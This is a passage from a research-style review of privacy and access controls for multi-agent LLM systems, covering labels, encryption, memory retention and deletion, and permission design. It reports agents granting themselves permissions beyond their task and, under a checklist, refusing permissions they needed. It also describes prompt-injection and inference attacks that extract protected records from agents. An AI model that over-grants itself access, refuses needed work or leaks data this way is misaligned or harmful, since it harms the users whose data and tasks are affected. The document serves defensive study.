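Several other systems limit what agents can pass on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks messages between agents against formal rules. *AgentCrypt* encrypts the data. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes training agents to reveal less.

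| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | A released item stays within its contract | Good candidates and contracts; every route passes through the monitor |
| ToolMinimize | Detected items marked as unnecessary don't reach the tool in their original form | The software detects the item; the tool's description is accurate |
| Fides | Data doesn't flow directly to anyone outside its list of readers | Every item has the correct label |
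| Maris | No monitored message or tool call breaks a written rule | The rules are right and the data is in the expected fields |
| AgentCrypt | Nobody without the right key can read tagged data | Someone has tagged all the private data correctly |
| Training against leakage | No fixed limit on what a trained agent reveals | The agents' secrets are independent and the agents work in a strict sequence |

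Xu and colleagues compared their protocol with simplified versions of such controls, but not with Fides or Maris, so nobody can yet say which works best on the same task.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels through every calculation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites Denning's 1976 work as a source of the idea. Fides uses one label for who may read an item and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text based on both. An ordinary program checks the labels, so an agent can't persuade it to ignore them.

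Applying this to a language model is awkward because anything in the model's context might influence what it writes. Once the diagnosis agent has read about Marsh's depression, the record's label applies to all its later messages, including one that reports only the bacteria in her urine. Fides avoids this by storing restricted values in variables. The agent sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its content. If the agent needs information about the content, a second model without tools can answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no, which reveals at most one bit.

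The reader lists also create a problem that Minimum-Necessary Communication is designed to solve. A free slot taken from a private calendar inherits the calendar's label, so the coordinator can't receive it unless someone authorises an exception, which computer scientists call declassification. Labels alone don't determine which exceptions are sensible. One way to decide is to choose the least revealing message that is sufficient.

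Costa and colleagues acknowledge a further gap in Fides. It blocks direct flows of data, but an observer can still infer secret information from which action the agent takes. If an agent contacts a kidney clinic's booking tool only for patients with kidney disease, the call reveals the diagnosis even if it contains no medical data. Closing this gap completely would in practice mean banning any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read something secret.

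The evaluation of Fides mainly tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. With its policies switched on, no real attack succeeded, compared with 152 against an unprotected agent. But on GPT-4o, Fides completed only about 50% of tasks on average across the four test environments, while the unprotected agent completed about 84%. The paper highlights an 8-point advantage over a simpler agent with the same checks. Costa and colleagues found that the stronger o1 model handled the variables better, which raised success in the travel environment from 41% to 68%. The evaluation did not measure how much surplus user data the labels would keep out of ordinary messages.

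*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When necessary, a separate model that can't see the conversation compares the proposed output with the protected records. Across eight attacks, 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

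FlowSeal also stopped one kind of leak through actions in a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts. An attacker asked the agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, then worked out which were real from the deletions it refused. This exposed 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. The software always runs the check, but a language model judges whether a text reveals a protected fact, and that judgement may be wrong.

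### Rules for each recipient

Maris's main example is a hospital where four agents find patients who need a check-up and text them. The agents share a group chat, so when the data analyst posts a list of patients, the supervisor and the epidemiologist receive names and phone numbers that only the outreach agent needs.

Under Maris, agents fill in forms with named fields instead of writing freely. The monitor treats a group message as a separate message to each recipient, so it can hide the phone number from the supervisor and the epidemiologist while the outreach agent receives the full record. Rules can also refer to time. One blocks a text message unless an agent has looked up the patient data within the past hour, which reduces the risk of contacting someone who has since opted out.

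Without Maris, patient data reached a compromised epidemiologist agent in 80% of tasks when it only listened, and in 75% when it also asked for the data. With Maris, both rates fell to zero, all the tasks still succeeded, and the checks took up about 4.9% of the running time. Cui and colleagues tested only 20 tasks per system, all on GPT-4o-mini. These limits matter less than they would for a filter based on a language model, because a fixed program applies a rule the same way every time.

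The rule is the weak point. If it hides the "phone" field but the analyst types the number into a general comment, the form is still valid and the number gets through. Cui and colleagues assume developers will write correct rules, though a model can help write them. GPT-4o drafted two rules ten times each, and every draft caught the violations, but one would also have blocked legitimate messages because it was missing quotation marks.

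### Encrypting the data

AgentCrypt, from JPMorgan, has four levels. The first has no protection. At the second, the tool that fetches data encrypts it before any agent sees it, and only recipients in permitted roles have the key. The third allows calculations, but only those who may read every input can read the result, as with the combined documents in Fides. At the fourth, software calculates with data without decrypting it, using fully homomorphic encryption.

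So if an agent selects the wrong record, an unauthorised recipient still can't read what it sends. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. In tests of the fourth level, agents chose the right data and the right calculation in at least 85% of cases. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong database (5.5%) and the wrong calculation (4.0%).

The AgentCrypt paper reports that privacy held in 100% of cases, including those where an agent returned a sum instead of the median the user had asked for. These cases count as private under the paper's definition because the user was allowed to see sums. But AgentCrypt doesn't limit what a permitted answer reveals. For example, the sum of a column with one patient is that patient's value. AgentCrypt also can't control what authorised agents say after they decrypt the data.

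The fourth level supports sums, minimums, maximums, percentiles and lookups, which would be enough for a hospital's statistics. But an agent can't use them to read Marsh's history and choose an antibiotic, so the clinic's agents would still need readable data.

### Training agents to reveal less

Asif and Amiri consider a chain of *N* agents, each of which has a secret of its own and passes its output to the next. They measure leakage as mutual information, which is zero if an output tells an observer nothing about the secret. If agent *i*'s output reveals at most ε*ᵢ* about its own secret, their bound on what the final output reveals about all the secrets is

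ε₁ × 2*ᴺ*⁻¹ + ε₂ × 2*ᴺ*⁻² + … + ε*ɴ*

For the clinic's three agents, this is 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃. Asif and Amiri conclude that the first agents in a chain need the strictest control.

The bound is an upper limit, so leakage may not double at each step. Asif and Amiri assume that the secrets are independent of each other. If the agents' public inputs are also independent of the secrets and of each other, a standard result in information theory gives the smaller bound ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃, because later agents can't restore information about a secret that was missing from the message they received. Measured leakage also grew much more slowly than doubling at each step. On medical questions with LLaMA-7B, the average leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the weights in the bound allow total leakage to grow tenfold.

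The training method penalises each agent for outputs that depend on its secret. It cut measured leakage by about 75% to 90% in most settings, but also lowered success on ordinary tasks by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points. In the five-agent LLaMA-7B chain, average leakage fell from 1.05 to 0.14, and the system blocked 70% of attempts to extract sensitive data, up from 21%.

A low score may also understate leakage, because the method estimates it with a neural network that can miss some of it. Asif and Amiri tested only models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, in chains of two to five agents. Their method requires retraining the models, which a clinic that rents them usually can't do.

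## What may be kept in shared memory

Permission to read data for a task doesn't include permission to store it. But sensitive data reached shared memory in nearly half of El Yagoubi and colleagues' two-agent runs.

An agent often has to read more of a record than it needs because it can't tell which part matters until it has seen the rest. Once it has its answer, the extra data should stay in shared memory only if a later task needs it, and that task can usually go back to the source with its own permissions.

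*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with the question "Do I have a meeting reminder?" To answer, an agent must open a notification that contains the sender's name, the time, an office location, a phone number and the full message. Any of these could help it recognise a reminder, but the user asked only for a yes or no. Without a limit on what may be stored, the details can end up in the agent's plan, its summary, a memory entry and its handover to the next agent.

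### From a request to a graph

Purpose IR is a system that works out from the user's request what an agent may keep. "IR" stands for intermediate representation, a compiler's term for the form a program takes between its source text and the code that runs. The system works in four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, reads the request but none of the data, and proposes what to look for.
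2. An ordinary program, the compiler, checks the proposal and turns it into a graph.
3. The system finds the evidence that the graph calls for and computes the results.
4. It builds the stored state from scratch, using only the results that the graph marks for release.

The graph is "typed", which means that each node declares what kind of value it can produce, such as a yes or no, a whole number or a single web link. There are three kinds of node:

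| Node | What it does | May it read raw data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf | Checks whether something exists, counts records, gets a value or fills in a short diagnosis | Yes, to find its declared target |
| Derived | Combines the results of earlier nodes | No |
| Sink | Releases a result or passes it to an action, such as sending a message | No |

The reminder question needs only one leaf, whose yes or no is also the released result. "Send the meeting link and meeting time to my assistant" needs one leaf to get the link, another to get the time, a derived node to combine them and a sink to send them. No step after the leaves can reopen the message, so no later step can add the phone number.

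The compiler rejects vague targets such as "notification" or "message body" because they describe a container, not a fact. A role description that lists "patient-specific data" as a requirement has the same fault. If the system finds two conflicting values where the graph allows one, it withholds both.

A check for existence can return yes, no or unknown, so a missing allergy record wouldn't look like a patient without allergies.

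### Two guarantees that depend on the program

Chen and colleagues prove two properties, release confinement and purpose noninterference. Release confinement means that every stored fact comes from a declared output and traces back only to information that the graph authorises for that output. Purpose noninterference means that two messages leave the same facts in storage if they give the same results at the leaves that feed the outputs. Two meeting reminders with different senders, rooms and phone numbers would therefore leave identical entries.

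Both properties hold only relative to the compiled program, and only if each part of the system works as specified. If the small model misreads the reminder question as a request for the meeting time, the compiler can produce a valid graph that stores the time without violating either property.

Chen and colleagues measured such misreadings on 300 requests that combined several pieces of information. The small model led to the right program for 194, and a model with 27 billion parameters for 288. Every version passed the privacy check on all 300, so in this test the mistakes made the results less useful but didn't release forbidden data.

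The properties also don't depend on how sensitive the answer is. If someone asks whether Marsh has ever had treatment for depression, the authorised result is just "yes", which may be the most sensitive fact in her record. Purpose IR would keep the date and the doctor's notes out of storage, but other rules have to determine who may read the answer and for how long.

### Results on 1,200 workflows

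The main test used 1,200 cases, divided equally between three agent frameworks. A fixed program checked whether the stored state excluded unauthorised content and whether it kept what the task required.

| Method | Privacy | Task success | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Small model filters by the request text | 96.2% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| Fides | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
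| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Purpose IR, no return to the raw data | 99.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Purpose IR, state not rebuilt from declared outputs | 34.9% | 71.2% | 24.2% |

Fides, the label-based system, was the best of the other high-privacy methods, 27.5 points behind on the combined measure.

The last two rows explain much of the result. Privacy depends on rebuilding the stored state from declared outputs, and task success depends on going back to the original data when the workflow's own output lacks a value. Going back to the original data is probably how Purpose IR completed more tasks than the unfiltered workflow, and it may account for part of the lead over Fides.

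A flat list of permitted fields scored the same as the graph in this test, because none of the 1,200 cases required the system to combine results. A clinic whose agents make simple queries could probably use such a list.

Chen and colleagues also ran the system on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that scores an agent's final action rather than its memory. With Purpose IR, 77.3% of actions were both private and helpful, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. Fides kept more actions private (95.9%, compared with 86.6% for Purpose IR), but only 37.3% of its actions were helpful. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, did the scoring, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

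### What cooperating agents reveal from memory

In Sharma and colleagues' paired dialogues, each agent had a memory of 147 personal details on average and could read only its own.

The leakage rates of roughly 1% to 5% can still expose several details in one conversation. If 100 of the 147 details an agent holds don't belong in the conversation, a 4% rate means it discloses four of them.

Over six turns, leakage rose threefold for only one of the three models in that comparison, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It rose 1.4-fold for Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed for Qwen3-8B. For almost every model, the leakage rate per turn peaked in the first or second turn, so capping conversation length would come too late to prevent much of the leakage.

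One set of instructions stressed that the agent must complete the task and share every necessary detail, but also told it not to share anything unnecessary or private. Leakage was 39% higher with these instructions than with none. A prompt that explained contextual integrity reportedly cut leakage by about 61% without making the agents less useful. The size of this effect is uncertain because the average rates behind the figure are much higher than those in the rest of the paper.

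Average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% whichever model received the messages, which suggests concentrating on the agent that holds the data. An agent can't repeat a detail that nobody stored, but Sharma and colleagues didn't vary the size of the memories, so their results can't show how much a smaller one would help.

### Who wrote an entry and who may read it

When several users and agents share a store, each entry needs a label. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a label that records which agent wrote the entry and when, what it came from and who may see it. Some of the researchers work for the vendor of MemClaw, the live commercial service on which they tested these labels.

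The researchers used the record of origins to trace 50 chains of entries, and in every case they got back to the first entry and found the correct writer at each step. Each chain had four entries, each derived from the one before.

At first, the limits on readers did not work when an agent fetched another group's entry by its identifier, because that route checked the customer's account but not the agent's group. The operator fixed the fault during the study, and all 36 such requests then failed. A system needs to apply the same rule to every route into its memory, or an agent can bypass the rule unintentionally.

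Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested a stricter rule on a larger scale. The system serves one owner, who talks to various people and agents. It labels every new item with its audience, meaning everyone present when it recorded the item. If it can't identify them all, it refuses to store the item. It later shows an item to the model only if

*V* ⊆ *A*

where *V* is everyone present now and *A* is the item's audience. If it can't identify someone in *V*, it allows only public items. The software applies this rule before the model runs, so a forbidden item never enters the model's context.

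A summary of several items may be read only by those allowed to read every one of them. Suppose the clinic is the owner, the diagnosis and treatment agents discussed Marsh's depression in one conversation, and the diagnosis and booking agents arranged her appointment in another. Of the three agents, only the diagnosis agent may read a summary of both conversations.

| Item | Audience, besides the clinic | Available when the booking agent is present? |
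| --- | --- | --- |
| Note on depression | Diagnosis, treatment | No |
| Appointment time | Diagnosis, booking | Yes |
| Summary of both | Diagnosis | No |

The combined summary is of little use because only the diagnosis agent can read it. Where possible, the system writes one summary for each audience instead. It can also widen the audience of a particular item through an explicit grant, but the grant doesn't cover summaries of that item.

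Liu tested two versions of the store on 10,000 invented histories. None of the 200,000 contexts the two versions produced contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of those from an ordinary search with no audience rule. The rule excludes these items by construction and should let none through, so this result mainly confirms that the software applies it correctly.

The audience rule's effect on useful results is more informative. With the rule, the first five search results contained 97.2% of the evidence that the people present needed and were entitled to see. Ordinary search returned only 67.4%, because entries about other people took up places in the results. Using a separate memory for each conversation returned 74.0%, because it missed facts that the same people had shared in other conversations.

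This approach has a weakness in a pipeline, because an agent can be present when information is shared without needing it. If the booking agent was in a group chat when another agent mentioned Marsh's depression, it belongs to the audience and can retrieve the note for any later job. Liu leaves limits on access within an audience out of scope, so a clinic would also need a rule like Purpose IR's to restrict what enters the store. The system also relies on identifying participants correctly, and a single misidentification gives someone the wrong data.

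Designs that leave more of this to the model have not solved the problem. *GateMem* (2026) tests shared assistants in settings such as medicine, where a relative may learn the time of an appointment but not the laboratory results. No method it covers reliably gave useful answers while also refusing unauthorised requests and respecting deletions. Putting the whole history in the prompt often gave the best overall score, but it required processing a lot of text.

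### When an entry expires

According to *AMV-L* (2026), most agent frameworks give each item a "time to live" and delete it when that time runs out. Using the same period for every item would not suit a clinic well, because the record of Marsh's penicillin allergy should be kept longer than the record of her next appointment time.

Summaries need their own expiry rule. If an agent summarises a note the day before the note expires, the summary may get a new retention period and last longer than the note. Disclosure contracts prevent this by making a derived item expire no later than its source.

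Marking an entry as expired is also different from removing it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found that none of five memory systems kept invalid entries out of use in every case.

### When a user deletes the source

In Liu's system, a summary drops out of use when any of its sources is revoked, but its text can remain on disk because Liu doesn't cover physical erasure.

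Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, put an invented secret in an agent's memory, built a summary and deleted the original entry. With the summary still in use, a single question recovered the secret in 68% of cases in one set of 200 profiles and 64% in another. It never did so in matching runs where the memory had not contained the secret.

That summary was a word-for-word copy, so the recovery isn't surprising. In a harder second test, the secret's three parts survived in separate entries, and the model had the information needed to combine them. No entry contained the whole secret, so a search for its exact text would have found nothing to delete. Three models still reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

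Removing every summary based on the deleted entry, or rebuilding each one from the remaining sources, cut recovery to zero. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly defines deletion to include both the content and any messages derived from it. But this works only if the system records which sources each summary came from. Saleh and colleagues' benchmark had a perfect record of these sources, but a real system may not.

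Deleted data can also survive in backups. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, encrypt every entry with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the entry. Destroying a source's key makes every entry derived from it unreadable, wherever copies are stored. In tests on ten long conversations, an attacker with every file and all current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had an independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

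This method also destroys entries that never used the deleted fact, simply because the model had it in view. If a user deletes a random share *p* of the conversation's turns, an entry written from *f* turns survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)*ᶠ*

If each turn has a 1% chance of being deleted, an entry based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 130 turns has a 27% chance. The measured losses fit this pattern. Deleting 1% of turns destroyed 3.8% of derived entries when the model wrote from four turns at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The model can rewrite lost entries from the surviving sources, but this takes an extra call for each affected session or group of turns.

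For the clinic, this favours short notes over one long summary of each visit. Deleting Marsh's message about depression would then be less likely to delete the note on her allergy too. The short notes also led to better answers in the experiment. Neither tracked summaries nor linked keys can remove a fact that Marsh repeated in another message, or a copy that left the system before she asked to have it deleted.

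### The Spanish authority's advice

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes a range of memory designs in its guide to AI agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). They range from a single store that holds all data and lets the agents choose what to use, to a separate memory for every purpose, case and user. The right degree of separation depends on the work, but the AEPD regards separation by purpose as the minimum. For example, a password that a user supplies for one purpose should not be available for another. In the clinic, that minimum would separate treatment from billing, and a stricter design would also separate Marsh's case from other patients'.

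The guide recommends storing only what the agent needs and setting strict time limits for each category of data and each component. It also suggests regularly removing outdated entries and unnecessary passwords. For some work, persistent memory should be off by default or the user should be able to turn it off, possibly only for high-risk subtasks. The AEPD notes that disabling memory is different from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

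The guide treats logs as a form of memory too. A language model that serves several purposes can accumulate prompts about the same person from all of them, especially when an outside company runs it. The AEPD therefore advises limiting the model's own log to the source and type of each request. The content can go into a separate log for each purpose.

Systems must also be designed from the start to support people's rights to see, correct and erase their data, restrict its use and object to it. To make this possible, the AEPD recommends a searchable catalogue of what is in memory and a record of where data came from, how it changed and who used it. Keeping such a record conflicts somewhat with keeping logs small, because a detailed history of Marsh's data is itself data about her. Recording links between entries without copying their content is one way to reduce this conflict. The clinic could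 then find every summary based on her message about depression without keeping another copy of the message in the log.

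## Who grants access: the user, the workflow owner or the software

Filters, disclosure contracts and memory rules enforce a decision about which agent may have which data, but someone or something has to make that decision first. At the clinic, the decision-maker could be Joan Marsh, the company that developed the agents, the clinic itself, a model acting as a filter, or the agent requesting the data.

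| Who decides | Information available | Gain from wider access | How often they can decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Her own wishes and circumstances, but little about what each agent does | Convenience, though she also suffers if the data leaks | A few times per job |
| Developer | How the agents work, but nothing about this clinic or patient | Fewer failed tasks and complaints | Once per version |
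| Organisation that owns the workflow | The job, its tools and its rules | Smoother work, and data it may want later | When the workflow changes, plus some exceptions |
| Filtering model | The task, the role descriptions and often the data | None of its own, though its provider may want fewer interruptions | On every transfer |
| Requesting agent | The current step of the task | More ways to finish the task | On every transfer |

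Software can decide as often as necessary, while the people who understand the consequences, or suffer them, can decide only occasionally.

The developer should not decide alone, because they don't know each user's circumstances. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is wrong both for a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and for one who never wants to share a passport number.

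The requesting agent has the opposite problem, because it is doing the task and its goal is to finish it. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested phone agents that answer permission pop-ups themselves and found that they grant permissions the task doesn't require. A four-step checklist in the prompt almost eliminated the unnecessary grants, but it also led the agents to refuse many permissions they needed.

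### Asking for a home address

Shi and colleagues propose "dynamic permission elevation" for cases like the home address, where the filter can't tell whether a role needs a field. A trusted third party would ask the user directly whether to grant access. The request would bypass the filter, and the job would continue if the user agreed.

The proposal doesn't specify who the third party is, what the request contains, how long the permission lasts or what starts the process. If the filter can't tell that the delivery needs an address, the gap will probably go unnoticed until the delivery agent reports a problem. That agent can then influence how the question is worded, unless the third party writes it independently.

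The wording of a permission request matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people guessing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better request helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

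Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| What the request shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
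| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further improvement from the log to the organised version may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

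Hossain and colleagues conclude that a request should quote the user's original restriction, state the exact action, describe its combined effect with earlier steps, and link to the evidence. The facts should come from a trusted record of events, not from the agent's account of them. For an informed answer, Marsh would also need to know how long the recipient keeps the data, whether it may pass the data on, and what happens if she refuses. A request for her address could contain the following:

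- **Her earlier instruction:** "Use my address only for letters from the clinic."
- **Action:** send "12 Mill Lane" to the courier's delivery agent, once.
- **Consequence:** the courier will know where she lives and that a pharmacy is sending her a parcel.
- **Evidence:** the delivery order, which she can open.
- **Limits:** the courier may not forward the address and must delete it after delivery.
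- **If she refuses:** she can collect the medicine from the pharmacy.

These are largely the terms of a disclosure contract, except for the instruction, the evidence and the alternative. The same software could therefore write the request and enforce the answer.

### What people allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions in areas such as health, travel and finance. For each type of data, they could always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Five questions included data the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much.

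Participants chose "always" for 33.8% of the necessary data and "never" for 10.7%. They chose "always" most often for entertainment data (55.6%) and least often for finance data (22.2%).

Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little, and nobody got every permission right. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Much of the oversharing therefore seems to come from mistakes about what data is needed, which someone who knows the workflow is better placed to judge. Participants also withheld necessary data, refusing to share a social security number 46.3% of the time when a task required it.

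Participants disagreed more about some types of data than others. For test and diagnostic results, the spread of answers implies that about 94% of them made the same choice. For account credentials and employment details, they split almost evenly. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses these answers, notes that the same person may share their location with one app but not another. A single default would therefore be wrong for many people. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) likewise concludes that general privacy norms aren't enough for making decisions on a particular person's behalf.

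### Predicting the answer

If people's choices are consistent, a model could learn them and stop asking. Wu and colleagues gave a language model, o3-mini, a participant's earlier choices, age, education, gender and attitudes to privacy. They combined it with a second program that looked for participants who had made similar choices.

| Test | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| No earlier choices | 66.9% |
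| Choices from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |
| Full history | 85.1% |
| Full history, most confident quarter of predictions | 94.4% |

A program that always allowed access would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were to share. Without any history, the model was slightly less accurate than that. With a full history, it was much more accurate, but it still granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused.

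The test also counted only "always" and "never" answers, although participants gave a one-time answer for more than half of the necessary data. These were presumably the hardest cases, where people were unsure or wanted to see the details, as Marsh might with her address. Accuracy was also poor for some data that people disagreed about, such as payment details (59.1%). Wu and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and suggest leaving uncertain decisions to the user.

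### Whether repeated requests wear people down

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of involving the user. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

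| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which sent some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second group sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

The standing rules were meant to settle decisions in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests, compared with 40.3% among people who judged every action.

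That comparison exaggerates the difference, because anyone with a "never" rule saw no request. For private data, ten of the 35 participants in the rules group had chosen "never". The gap is smaller when all 35 are counted, but it remains. The assistant read the bank transactions of 17 (49%) and the private messages of 19 (54%), compared with 35% for both among people who judged every action. Yan also recruited some of the rules group separately, so participants weren't all randomly assigned.

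A session of 18 actions is too short to show fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best figures on that, for a coding agent whose users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

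Attention seems to wear down during a session, but 83% of testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and a shell command is harder for many people to judge than a request for a home address. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

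Smaller studies suggest how the habit forms. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests stop. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. This is also a problem for predicted permissions, because a model trained on such clicks would reproduce the user's haste as if it were a preference.

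Asking users fewer questions, each about a larger decision, may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. *Options, Not Clicks* tested permissions limited to a set scope, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with an interface that offered them, and they no longer had to answer further requests within the same scope.

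### Letting a model decide

Most commercial products either ask the user for approval constantly or use an automatic reviewer. Michael and Roesner examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents in mid-2026. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between approving a stream of actions and trusting a model whose decisions they couldn't see clearly or control.

*PrivacyFlow* describes a compromise in which a planning model works out what each recipient would learn, then approves the plan, blocks it or consults the user. Across six models, this check reduced the number of steps with a privacy failure by 53% to 80% compared with the same agents without it. It also made the agents less useful, in one case lowering the average task score from 0.902 to 0.716.

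How often the user had to answer depended almost entirely on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3.1% of steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.3% and GPT-5.4 in 89.4%. If approved consultations count as successes, GPT-5.4 handled 98.2% of task sequences acceptably, up from 69.9%. But another model played the user and accepted most plans, so the 98.2% mainly reflects how often GPT-5.4 asked. Real people might refuse more plans at first, and they would probably read them less carefully after a few hundred questions.

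A clinic that gave this job to a model would also find its access policy changing whenever it changed models.

### The case for the workflow owner

Zhang and colleagues advise the workflow owner to set the limits together with a data steward (the person who oversees how an organisation uses a set of data), a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field. The owner can then build the limits into the system through lists of permitted sources, queries that return only certain fields, and checks before each tool call.

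The clinic is well placed to decide access because it knows what its medication agent does, can test which fields the agent needs, and can reuse the result for thousands of patients. It can spend an hour on a decision that a patient would make in 16 seconds. The steward is useful because the clinic, as workflow owner, may prefer wide access, which saves work when the job changes.

Zhang and colleagues offer this as advice and didn't test how well owners decide. An owner who has never run a removal test may just copy the fields the old software used.

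The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted people and organisations who disagreed about how to give agents access to data. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* reports that many wanted granular control, where a person or organisation chooses in advance what an agent may access for each purpose. Some of them expected people to allow access to more data once the system had proved reliable. Others favoured wide access from the start, because an agent with more context can learn, perform better and give more personal results.

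The ICO's position is closer to the first group's. It says organisations should not give an agent access to data just because it might be useful later, and that they need a justifiable reason for the access they do allow. It also doubts that members of the public have the knowledge to maintain such controls without help, so it expects suppliers to do much of the work before they sell a system.

Both groups have a point, but they may have different products in mind. The clinic's agents do the same few jobs every day, so the clinic can list what they need. A personal assistant might plan a holiday in the morning and dispute a bill in the afternoon, so a list written in advance would either be very long or constantly omit something the assistant needed. Opening access gradually suits the assistant better, provided that each new grant covers a particular purpose and grants don't simply accumulate.

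### Data about other people

Suppose Marsh's medical history shows that her sister Ruth has the same kidney disease. Marsh can agree to share her own diagnosis, but Ruth isn't a patient at the clinic and nobody has asked her. Researchers call this interdependent privacy. It also arises with contact lists, group photos and shared calendars.

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 short scenarios in which someone was about to share data that concerned several people. More than 90% of the time, six of the models recognised that the data belonged to more than one person. Seven scored below 74% at naming the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

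The first result is weaker than it looks because the right answer was always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. For appropriateness the right answer was always "no", so the low scores mean that models often approved sharing they should have refused. The test doesn't measure how often they would refuse legitimate sharing. The models were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may do better. Still, a filter can't reliably protect Ruth's data if it doesn't identify that she is affected.

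PrivacyFlow blocks high-risk transfers of other people's data however useful they are. In medicine, blocking them could be harmful, since a family history of kidney disease may affect the diagnosis. A less specific message is often enough. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 participants nine versions of a message in each of several scenarios, varying the amount of detail and how easily a reader could identify the person concerned. Participants judged the versions from the position of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. One participant, whose friend's agent was passing on news of the participant's traumatic experience, accepted the general versions and rejected the detailed ones.

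Participants were also less willing to accept an AI agent sharing identifying details than a person doing so. Permission to tell a friend something therefore doesn't automatically extend to the friend's agent.

The diagnosis agent could receive "a close relative has the same disease" instead of Ruth's name. This protects her less if Marsh has only one close relative, and it doesn't amount to Ruth's consent.

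### Dividing the decisions

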